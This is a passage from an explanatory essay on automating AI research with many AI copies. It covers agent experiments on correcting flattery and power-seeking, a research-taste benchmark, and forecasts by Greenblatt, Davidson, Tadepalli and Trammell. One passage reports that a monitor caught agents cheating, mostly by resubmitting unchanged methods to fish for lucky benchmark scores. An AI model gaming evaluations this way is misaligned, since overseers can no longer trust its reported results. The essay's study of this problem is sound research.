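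Sharing results may have mattered as much as the number of attempts. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum from the work on flattery, the agents closed 17% of the gap instead of 23%. Each figure comes from one run, so the difference may be chance. The agents' methods were also similar, with 98% of those for flattery using the same basic approach. Giving each of five agents a different human idea to start from did not help, in contrast to the nine-agent study. The two results are hard to reconcile, but the shared forum and reading list may have drawn Chen's agents back to the same methods.

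Agents can exploit even a good scoring measure when they can easily make many attempts. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts across all the runs, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky result. Agents making a million attempts could find many more lucky scores, so a search of that size would be worthwhile only if the benchmarks were much less noisy.

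In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct the same ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best solution closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This is impressive for a weaker model, but the test covered only those ten faults, and the released model also had to behave well in many other ways.

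### Newer methods and slower tests

Correcting a known fault with known techniques is easier than inventing a new one. To push the agents towards more original work, Chen and colleagues ran two more searches that accepted a method only if an AI judge rated it novel enough. The judge rated the winning methods much more novel than the human ideas, and they did at least as well on the benchmarks as methods from ordinary runs. In simulated conversations, the novel method for reducing power-seeking did much better than the ordinary one, but the novel method for reducing flattery did worse.

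The agents could try so many methods because each took only about half an hour to train. Chen and colleagues warn that some harder faults may appear only when a model works on a task for days, so testing each idea could require many long runs. A laboratory could then test far fewer ideas, and the quality of each would matter more.

Some gaps in quality are also too wide for extra attempts to close. Suppose an agent's training methods achieve, on average, 10% of the gain from the best human method, and their gains follow an exponential distribution. About one method in 22,000 would then match or beat the human one. If the average were 2%, only about one in 5 × 10²¹ would. These figures depend entirely on the assumed tail of the distribution, but they show how quickly a widening gap in ability can rule out success for any realistic number of copies.

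### Choosing between research proposals

A large group of agents can generate thousands of proposals but carry out only a few, so somebody has to choose among them. Researchers call skill at choosing worthwhile questions and experiments "research taste". *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models do this for AI safety research. A model wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. In each of the final benchmark's 92 pairs of proposals, one researcher was strongly confident that one proposal was clearly better, and the model being tested has to identify it.

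Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, more than any other model. Nearly all the others did no better than chance, including Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind the agents that beat 28 human researchers. Those agents evidently didn't need good judgement about proposals, because they could test a method on the benchmark in half an hour.

Baig and colleagues estimate that a human expert would agree with the labels on 77% of the pairs, and even this took a good deal of filtering. Researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals, barely above chance. Restricting the data to confident judgements after discussion raised agreement to 68%. There may therefore be no reliable checker, human or AI, for a typical pair of proposals.

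We can convert these percentages into numbers of ideas. If quality and a judge's scores both follow normal curves with correlation r, the judge picks the better of two random proposals with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

An accuracy of 60% corresponds to a correlation (r) of about 0.31, and 77% to about 0.75. As explained earlier, the expected quality of the chosen idea is r times that of the true best. A model with Fable 5's judgement would do about as well choosing from 100 proposals as a human expert choosing from four, and about as well choosing from a million as the expert choosing from 27. The calculation assumes the researchers' labels are correct, and both correlations would be lower for ordinary pairs without a clear winner. But it suggests that making up for poor judgement takes a very large number of extra ideas.

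Baig and colleagues tested five models at different levels of effort, which set how long a model thinks. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at its lowest level to 60% at its highest, but none of the other four models improved consistently. These tests varied how much work a single model did, and did not include a panel of different models or of copies of one model.

A panel of copies might do even worse than a single copy. Each proposal answers a question, and models tend to favour whichever proposal answers the question more directly, although they are instructed not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but its overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. If its copies share this bias, a majority vote among them would be wrong even more often.

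With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points, so the ranking of models is unreliable. Still, doing well at other work evidently doesn't guarantee good judgement about proposals. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents.

Poor judgement does more damage when nobody can test the finished research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that automated safety research could convince people that a dangerous AI system is safe, even if the agents doing the research are not trying to deceive anyone. If fallible human judgement is the only check on results, some mistakes will be accepted. A thousand agents would produce many more results for the same few experts to read, and if the agents are copies of one model, many of those results could contain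 the same mistake and appear to confirm each other.

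## Forecasts for companies staffed by AI copies

Nobody has yet run an AI company whose researchers are all AI copies. To predict how fast one would progress, forecasters have to reason from what they know about human researchers, and their answers depend heavily on how they compare extra copies with better ones.

### Three imagined companies

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine three AI companies with very different staff. Each has the same total compute, equal to 10 million H100s (a common AI chip) running for a year.

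| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability | All at the median of a leading AI company | The usual mix | All among the world's best |
| Working time | One week | One year | 50 years |
| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI copies work 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of work in one calendar year. Computers seem 50 times slower to them than to us, which is why the table lists them with fewer chips for a longer time.

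Compared with NormalCorp, SlowCorp has a fifth of the staff, a fiftieth of the time and nobody above the median. Greenblatt, who wrote most of the essay, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. Going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is a similar change in the same direction, so he expects AutomatedCorp to make progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is about 20 times. He argues that anyone who thinks AutomatedCorp would be only slightly faster than NormalCorp should explain why SlowCorp would be so much slower.

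Greenblatt allows for duplicated work by setting a 50-fold increase in staff at AutomatedCorp against only a fivefold cut at SlowCorp. This is roughly equivalent to a parallelization exponent of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 people and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000, since 5^0.7 and 50^0.3 are both about 3. If numbers, speed and ability each multiply the pace, the extra copies make AutomatedCorp only about three times as fast as a company of 4,000, and their speed and ability account for the other factor of six. At an exponent of 0.3, a company would need about 87 million researchers to get the whole 20-fold gain from numbers. The essay is mainly a forecast about very fast and very able researchers, and it gives little reason to think that ordinary ones could produce the same gain.

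### Whether the two steps are alike

Greenblatt discusses several reasons why the step up from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp might be smaller than the step down to SlowCorp, and one of them concerns exceptional scientists. SlowCorp has the same median researcher as NormalCorp but lacks its best ones, while AutomatedCorp has a higher median but nobody better than NormalCorp's best. If a few very good people produce most of a company's progress, losing them would hurt far more than gaining thousands like them would help. He could have made the steps match by giving AutomatedCorp some researchers better than any human, but he thought readers would find that harder to imagine.

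Adding staff without adding computing may also help less than losing staff hurts. Similarly, a farmer who loses 99% of her water will grow much less wheat, but a hundred times as much water may hardly help without more land. Greenblatt doubts that AI research depends on such a narrow balance between staff and computing, because the computing available for it grew more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years.

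He also asks readers to imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than we do and whose best AI researchers are only as good as our median ones. NormalCorp would seem greatly accelerated to them, and they could use the same arguments to predict that it would gain little from this. He thinks we should expect the next step to be worth about as much as the last, unless we have specific evidence that returns run out at about the human level. The thought experiment is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that today's companies are near a limit, but it doesn't establish how large either step is.

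A more serious problem, which commenters on the essay found, is that much of SlowCorp's difficulty would come from using methods designed for a different kind of company. AI researchers have developed their methods for the present ratio of people to chips, but SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher and one week to use them, which is less time than a leading company's main training runs take. If the industry had always worked under SlowCorp's constraints, it would have automated more of its routine experiments and designed training runs that finish in a day. SlowCorp would still be slower than NormalCorp, but the commenter who raised this point couldn't guess by how much.

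This objection weakens the argument considerably. AutomatedCorp would have plenty of labour to adapt its methods, so its gain should be compared only with the part of SlowCorp's loss that comes from having fewer, slower and less able staff. Readers who imagine SlowCorp struggling are probably also counting the loss from poorly adapted methods.

Another commenter proposed a SlowCorp whose 800 people work one four-hour session a year for 50 years, while 200,000 chips run continuously. They would work about as many hours as before, but the commenter expected them to achieve much more because experiments could finish between sessions. Greenblatt asks readers to ignore such differences in how long computers have to run. The commenter agreed in principle but couldn't set them aside when making the comparison.

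Greenblatt and Lifland also assume that the problem of copies thinking alike is already solved. AI researchers could each match the best human and still do worse as a group if they all missed the same ideas. Suppose each of AutomatedCorp's 200,000 copies proposes one idea, and the quality of these ideas has a correlation of 0.9 between copies. The best idea would be about as good as the best of eight independent ones. If NormalCorp's 4,000 people also proposed one idea each, with a correlation of 0.5, their best would be about as good as the best of 120 independent ones. The copies' ideas would then have to be more than one standard deviation better on average for their best idea to match NormalCorp's.

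### Turning ability into numbers

Many models of AI progress measure research labour as a single quantity, so forecasters have to convert better researchers into a larger number of ordinary ones. Tom Davidson, who has built several of these models, has explained the conversion with round numbers. He supposes that making every researcher one standard deviation more able has the same effect as tripling the staff, and that either change makes progress 1.5 times as fast. These figures imply a parallelization exponent of about 0.37.

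Davidson then assumes that each further standard deviation has the same effect. A tenfold increase in pace takes about 5.7 standard deviations, because 1.5^5.7 is about 10. In the model, this increase is equivalent to having roughly 500 times the staff, because 3^5.7 is a little over 500.

Davidson was replying to a reader who doubted that any number of ordinary people could do in a month what a far more able AI could. He accepted that in reality perhaps no number of average people could match a super-genius. He thinks the forecast can still be right, because it uses the 500 people only as an intermediate step. The forecast requires each standard deviation to speed up progress by a factor of 1.5, whether or not 500 real people could produce the same result.

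The model also assumes that tripling the number of copies always helps by the same factor, however many there already are. Davidson calls this extremely unrealistic for literal copies. But he expects most of the growth in the model's "copies" to represent increasing ability, for which constant gains are more plausible. He therefore hopes the two unrealistic assumptions roughly cancel out.

That is a reasonable defence of a forecast about pace, but it means the 500 is not an estimate of how many ordinary researchers it takes to match one exceptional researcher. The defence also depends on how a company uses its computers. If it mostly runs more copies of the same model, the forecast will include large gains from the extra copies, even though Davidson doesn't believe in such gains.

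The assumption of equal gains is also very hard to check far from the average, because on a normal curve only about one person in 150 million is 5.7 standard deviations above the mean. The gains nearer the middle are uncertain too. Davidson had assumed that AI researchers would progress four times as fast with a tenfold increase in effective training compute, a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power. When he recalculated this from a survey of laboratory staff and an estimate by Greenblatt, he got 2.2 times. He said the gap suggested that he might have given ability too much weight.

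### Keeping ability and numbers apart

Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year students could out-research Alec Radford, and his model does not convert researcher quality into numbers of researchers. He defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency as how much research a given amount of computing produces on those tasks. Raising efficiency is therefore like adding copies.

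Capability limits how much the copies can achieve. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, unlimited copies multiply research capacity by at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how well one task can substitute for another. At Tadepalli's estimate of σ = 0.61, this ceiling is the sixfold increase mentioned earlier when AI can do half of the tasks, but about 370-fold when it can do 90%. A modest increase in what each copy can do may therefore be worth more than any number of additional copies.

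Progress can keep accelerating without more chips or people only if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles both the supply of AI labour and this ceiling. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of effort doubles the labour supply 1.07 times (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and the ceiling 3.45 times (0.60 to 8.22). Both figures are above 1 in 49% of his simulations.

The labour supply grows more slowly than the ceiling in 80% of the simulations. So although Tadepalli rejects the idea that numbers can replace ability, his estimates suggest that AI companies are more likely to run short of copies than of capability. The model assumes that recent trends continue and leaves out the computing needed for experiments.

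Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) also model the wider economy in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* and find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. Higher output pays for more research, and advances in one sector help research in others. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to unlimited growth within six years. Like Tadepalli's, this result depends on AI becoming able to do more kinds of work, so it doesn't show that copies with fixed abilities would be enough.

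### Research taste as the unit

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a forecast that measures researchers by their research taste, which here includes how well they learn from experiments. The forecasters, who include Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, consider taste a much more natural unit than the number of parallel workers. In their model, research effort is the rate at which a company runs experiments multiplied by the average taste of its researchers. A company whose researchers have poor taste can compensate by running more experiments, but only if it has enough computers.

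The forecasters assume that human taste is log-normal and that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from experiments as the median researcher. That is a factor of about 1.53 per standard deviation, close to Davidson's 1.5. The spread in taste is also similar to the spread in Q, which measures lasting differences between physicists in how many citations their papers attract. The standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 0.42 for taste and 0.46 for Q. This agreement is mildly reassuring, although citations and the value of experiments are different things.

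The forecasters also surveyed 12 people about how taste varies among researchers. The answers implied that taste rises by nearly the same factor per standard deviation from the 90th percentile to the top as from the median to the top. The ratio of the two rates was 1.01 if "the top" meant the best of 1,000 researchers and 0.95 if it meant the best of 100. This gives some support for using a constant factor within the human range, but the forecasters acknowledge that 12 opinions are very weak evidence.

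The forecasts use roughly the same factor for AI systems better than any human, until taste approaches an assumed limit. An AI system nine standard deviations above the human median would have about 50 times the median taste. One reader said he had no idea whether anyone that far above the median could find research ideas 50 times as good.

The same reader thought that averaging everybody's taste gives too little weight to leaders, who choose directions for the whole company. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, three of whom have 3.7 times the median taste. Replacing those three with median researchers would lower the company's average taste by less than 1%. But if the three decide what the other 997 work on, losing them could harm the company's research much more than that. One of the forecasters replied that they had meant to replace the average with something better but had run out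 of time.

If one person with excellent research taste can direct thousands of ordinary researchers, a company still needs exceptional people but may need only a few. AI copies could make that arrangement cheap, since a company could use its best model to choose the experiments and a weaker one to carry them out.

It is unclear how good AI research taste already is. By mid-2026 the forecasters put the gap between median and top researchers at 4 to 4.35 times, partly because of early results from a new evaluation. Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in that evaluation, which used research-taste tasks with checkable answers. But it scored near chance on the TASTE benchmark, which involved judging safety proposals. The two tests measure different skills, and a model may learn to choose well only where it can find out whether it was right.

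In 38% of simulations using the December 2025 version of the model, taste improves fast enough that each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, even if coding and computing stay the same. With median assumptions, however, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before.

### Too few computers for experiments

A company with a million excellent programmers still has to wait for its training runs. In the AI Futures model, doubling the coding staff raises effective coding labour by about 40% (an exponent of 0.5). The model then combines this labour with computing for experiments, so even unlimited coding can't raise the pace above a certain level. The forecasters' 90% interval for the pace with unlimited coding runs from 2 to 201 times the pace without it, which is too wide to be very useful.

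Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current and former researchers at leading AI companies about a similar scenario. They imagined that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast. In this scenario, computing power for experiments kept growing at its usual rate, and the copies ran on separate chips.

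| Researcher | Normal duration of the progress | Duration with AI copies | Increase in pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5-fold |
| 1 | 10 years | 4–5 years | 2- to 2.5-fold |
| 1 | 30 years | 10 years | 3-fold |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3-fold |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20-fold |
| 4 | 3 years | 0.3 years | 10-fold |
| 4 | 10 years | 3–4 years | 2.5- to 3.3-fold |
| 5 | 3 years | 1 year | 3-fold |
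| 5 | 10 years | 1–2 years | 5- to 10-fold |

Forethought summarises the answers as 2 to 20 times the present pace. The copies supply 900 times as much labour, so a 20-fold gain implies an exponent of only 0.44, and a twofold gain implies 0.1. Most of the researchers cited the time experiments take to run as their reason. One said that his company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips.

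Fast workers speed up a project by much less than their own speedup because they still have to wait for experiments. Suppose a project spends half its time waiting for experiments and half on work that people do. If the staff become 30 times as fast, the project still takes 52% as long as before, so it goes 1.9 times as fast. If waiting takes only 10% of the time, it goes 7.7 times as fast. For AutomatedCorp's staff to achieve a 20-fold gain purely by working 50 times as fast, waiting could take up no more than about 3% of the original project.

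The copies could do better by learning more from each experiment, but the researchers disagreed about how much more was possible. One thought experimental results are so noisy that competent people already choose experiments nearly as well as anyone could. Another expected the value of experiments to follow a power law, so better choices would find more of the few that matter most. Their estimates of the gain from allocating staff and chips better ranged from 5% to 100-fold.

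Small experiments are a possible way round the shortage of computing power. They need little of it, and the time people spend writing code often limits how many get run, so AI copies could run many more. But some methods work only in large models. For example, training a model on human ratings of its answers works for GPT-3 and GPT-4, but one researcher thought it might not improve the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2. A company that tested the idea only on small models might have dropped it.

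Forethought found the five researchers through its interviewers' contacts and thinks they probably expected faster progress than most of their colleagues. They also made their estimates before AI agents could do much research, so the estimates are informed guesses. But the scenario is a cleaner comparison than AutomatedCorp in one respect, because it changes the number and speed of researchers without making them more able.

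### A cap on useful copies

Even a company with plenty of chips would have to find useful work for all its copies. Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for the means of dividing research into pieces, coordinating them and putting the results back together. His example is software for running teams of AI agents. In his July 2026 model, useful research input is the smaller of two quantities:

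useful input = min(research labour available, research labour that the technology can absorb)

Suppose AutomatedCorp could find useful work for only 20,000 of its 200,000 copies. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.3, its larger workforce alone would make it 1.6 times as fast as NormalCorp (5^0.3) instead of about three times as fast. Another million copies would not make it faster until the company found better ways to organise them.

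What happens after AI takes over research depends on how quickly the cap rises. Trammell describes three cases:

- If the cap rises at least as fast as the supply of research labour, it makes no difference, and the usual models give the right answer.
- If it rises more slowly than the labour supply but faster than technology as a whole, progress still accelerates without limit, but it takes longer to do so.
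- If it rises only fast enough to sustain steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than a shortage of ways to use them. If so, the history of growing fields can't show where the cap is, because those fields never reached it.

One reason for a cap is that some steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but each experiment takes just as long unless the chips become faster. The company also could not avoid the wait by trying everything at once, because a model with 10 trillion parameters has 2^(10 trillion) possible versions even if each parameter can take only two values.

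Copies also have to pursue different plans and learn from each other's results. Trammell considers their shared biases a severe limitation at present, though he expects developers to eventually make teams of AI agents more varied than human teams. A new copy also has the advantage of starting out with everything the others know, and it can read their code and experiment logs without years of training. Switching from people to AI could therefore raise the cap a great deal, but he thinks a cap would remain.

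*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) goes further, arguing that insights come one after another and that adding copies doesn't help produce them at all. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could get through a year of such work in under four days, but a hundred copies at normal speed could not. This seems too strong, because in the TopCoder contest on antibody sequences, one entrant had the crucial insight, and a larger group was more likely to include that person. The argument is more convincing when each insight depends on the last, because people then can't look for them all at the same time.

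*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a forecast that depends heavily on ignoring the cap. It uses a constant exponent of 0.75 and projects that AI research could raise the economy's productivity about 50-fold in a decade, equal to more than 300 years of progress at the usual rate. A note to the calculation cites Trammell's point that AI researchers might do the most easily divided tasks first, so the exponent would fall as their numbers grew. Greenblatt allows for something similar by lowering the exponent from 0.7 to 0.3, but even 0.3 implies that more copies always help.

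### What would change the forecasters' minds

Greenblatt and Lifland's argument would fail if SlowCorp could make nearly as much progress as NormalCorp, and they accept that anyone who believes this should expect little from automation. They would also take seriously an experiment that varied the amount of research labour, or a detailed account of AI research showing that returns diminish at about today's level. But they give little weight to general patterns from other fields, which make up most of the historical evidence economists have, because the imagined aliens could cite the same patterns and be wrong.

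Davidson's conversion would overstate the value of ability if each extra standard deviation helped less towards the top of the range. He suggests comparing how fast progress would be with the best researcher and with the tenth best. He guesses that the gains increase near the top, because the most able person can find ideas that nobody else could notice. If he is right, his model underestimates what better AI can do, and converting ability into numbers of researchers makes even less sense.

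For Tadepalli, the most useful evidence would be a better measurement of how quickly efficiency improves. In the fifth of his simulations where efficiency improves fastest, progress keeps accelerating 85% of the time, while in the slowest fifth it never does. Existing estimates of the rate of improvement differ by a factor of ten.

The AI Futures forecasts are harder to disprove in the near term. The forecasters plan to revise their dates as they learn how much AI speeds up coding and how much models improve when they work for longer. But Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he expected little evidence within a year about what happens after AI takes over research, and that disagreements about how to build the forecasting model mattered more.

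Trammell proposes the most direct test, in which researchers would give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and a fixed period to work on it. If progress depended on the square root of the number of agents, each tenfold increase in agents would multiply progress by about 3.2. If the software could coordinate only 300 agents, groups of 1,000 and 10,000 would do equally well. Better coordination software should then raise the number of agents at which results level off.

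The results could also level off because NanoGPT had become too hard to improve, and Trammell warns that an experiment would have to separate the two explanations. Comparing one agent working for a hundred days with a hundred agents working for one day would help. Both use the same amount of labour, so if the single agent got further, the difference would show how much the group lost by working in parallel. In the paper accompanying his article, Trammell also suggests examining past improvements to NanoGPT. If most of them work independently, many researchers could have found them at the same time, but if each depends on earlier ones, extra researchers would have been much less useful.

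Running the test with two models, one clearly more able than the other, would also check Davidson's conversion. Suppose 30 copies of the weaker model made as much progress as 10 of the stronger. If 3,000 of the weaker also matched 1,000 of the stronger, the three-to-one rate would hold over that range. If the weaker copies instead levelled off below what 10 of the stronger could achieve with more time, adding more weaker copies would not close the gap.
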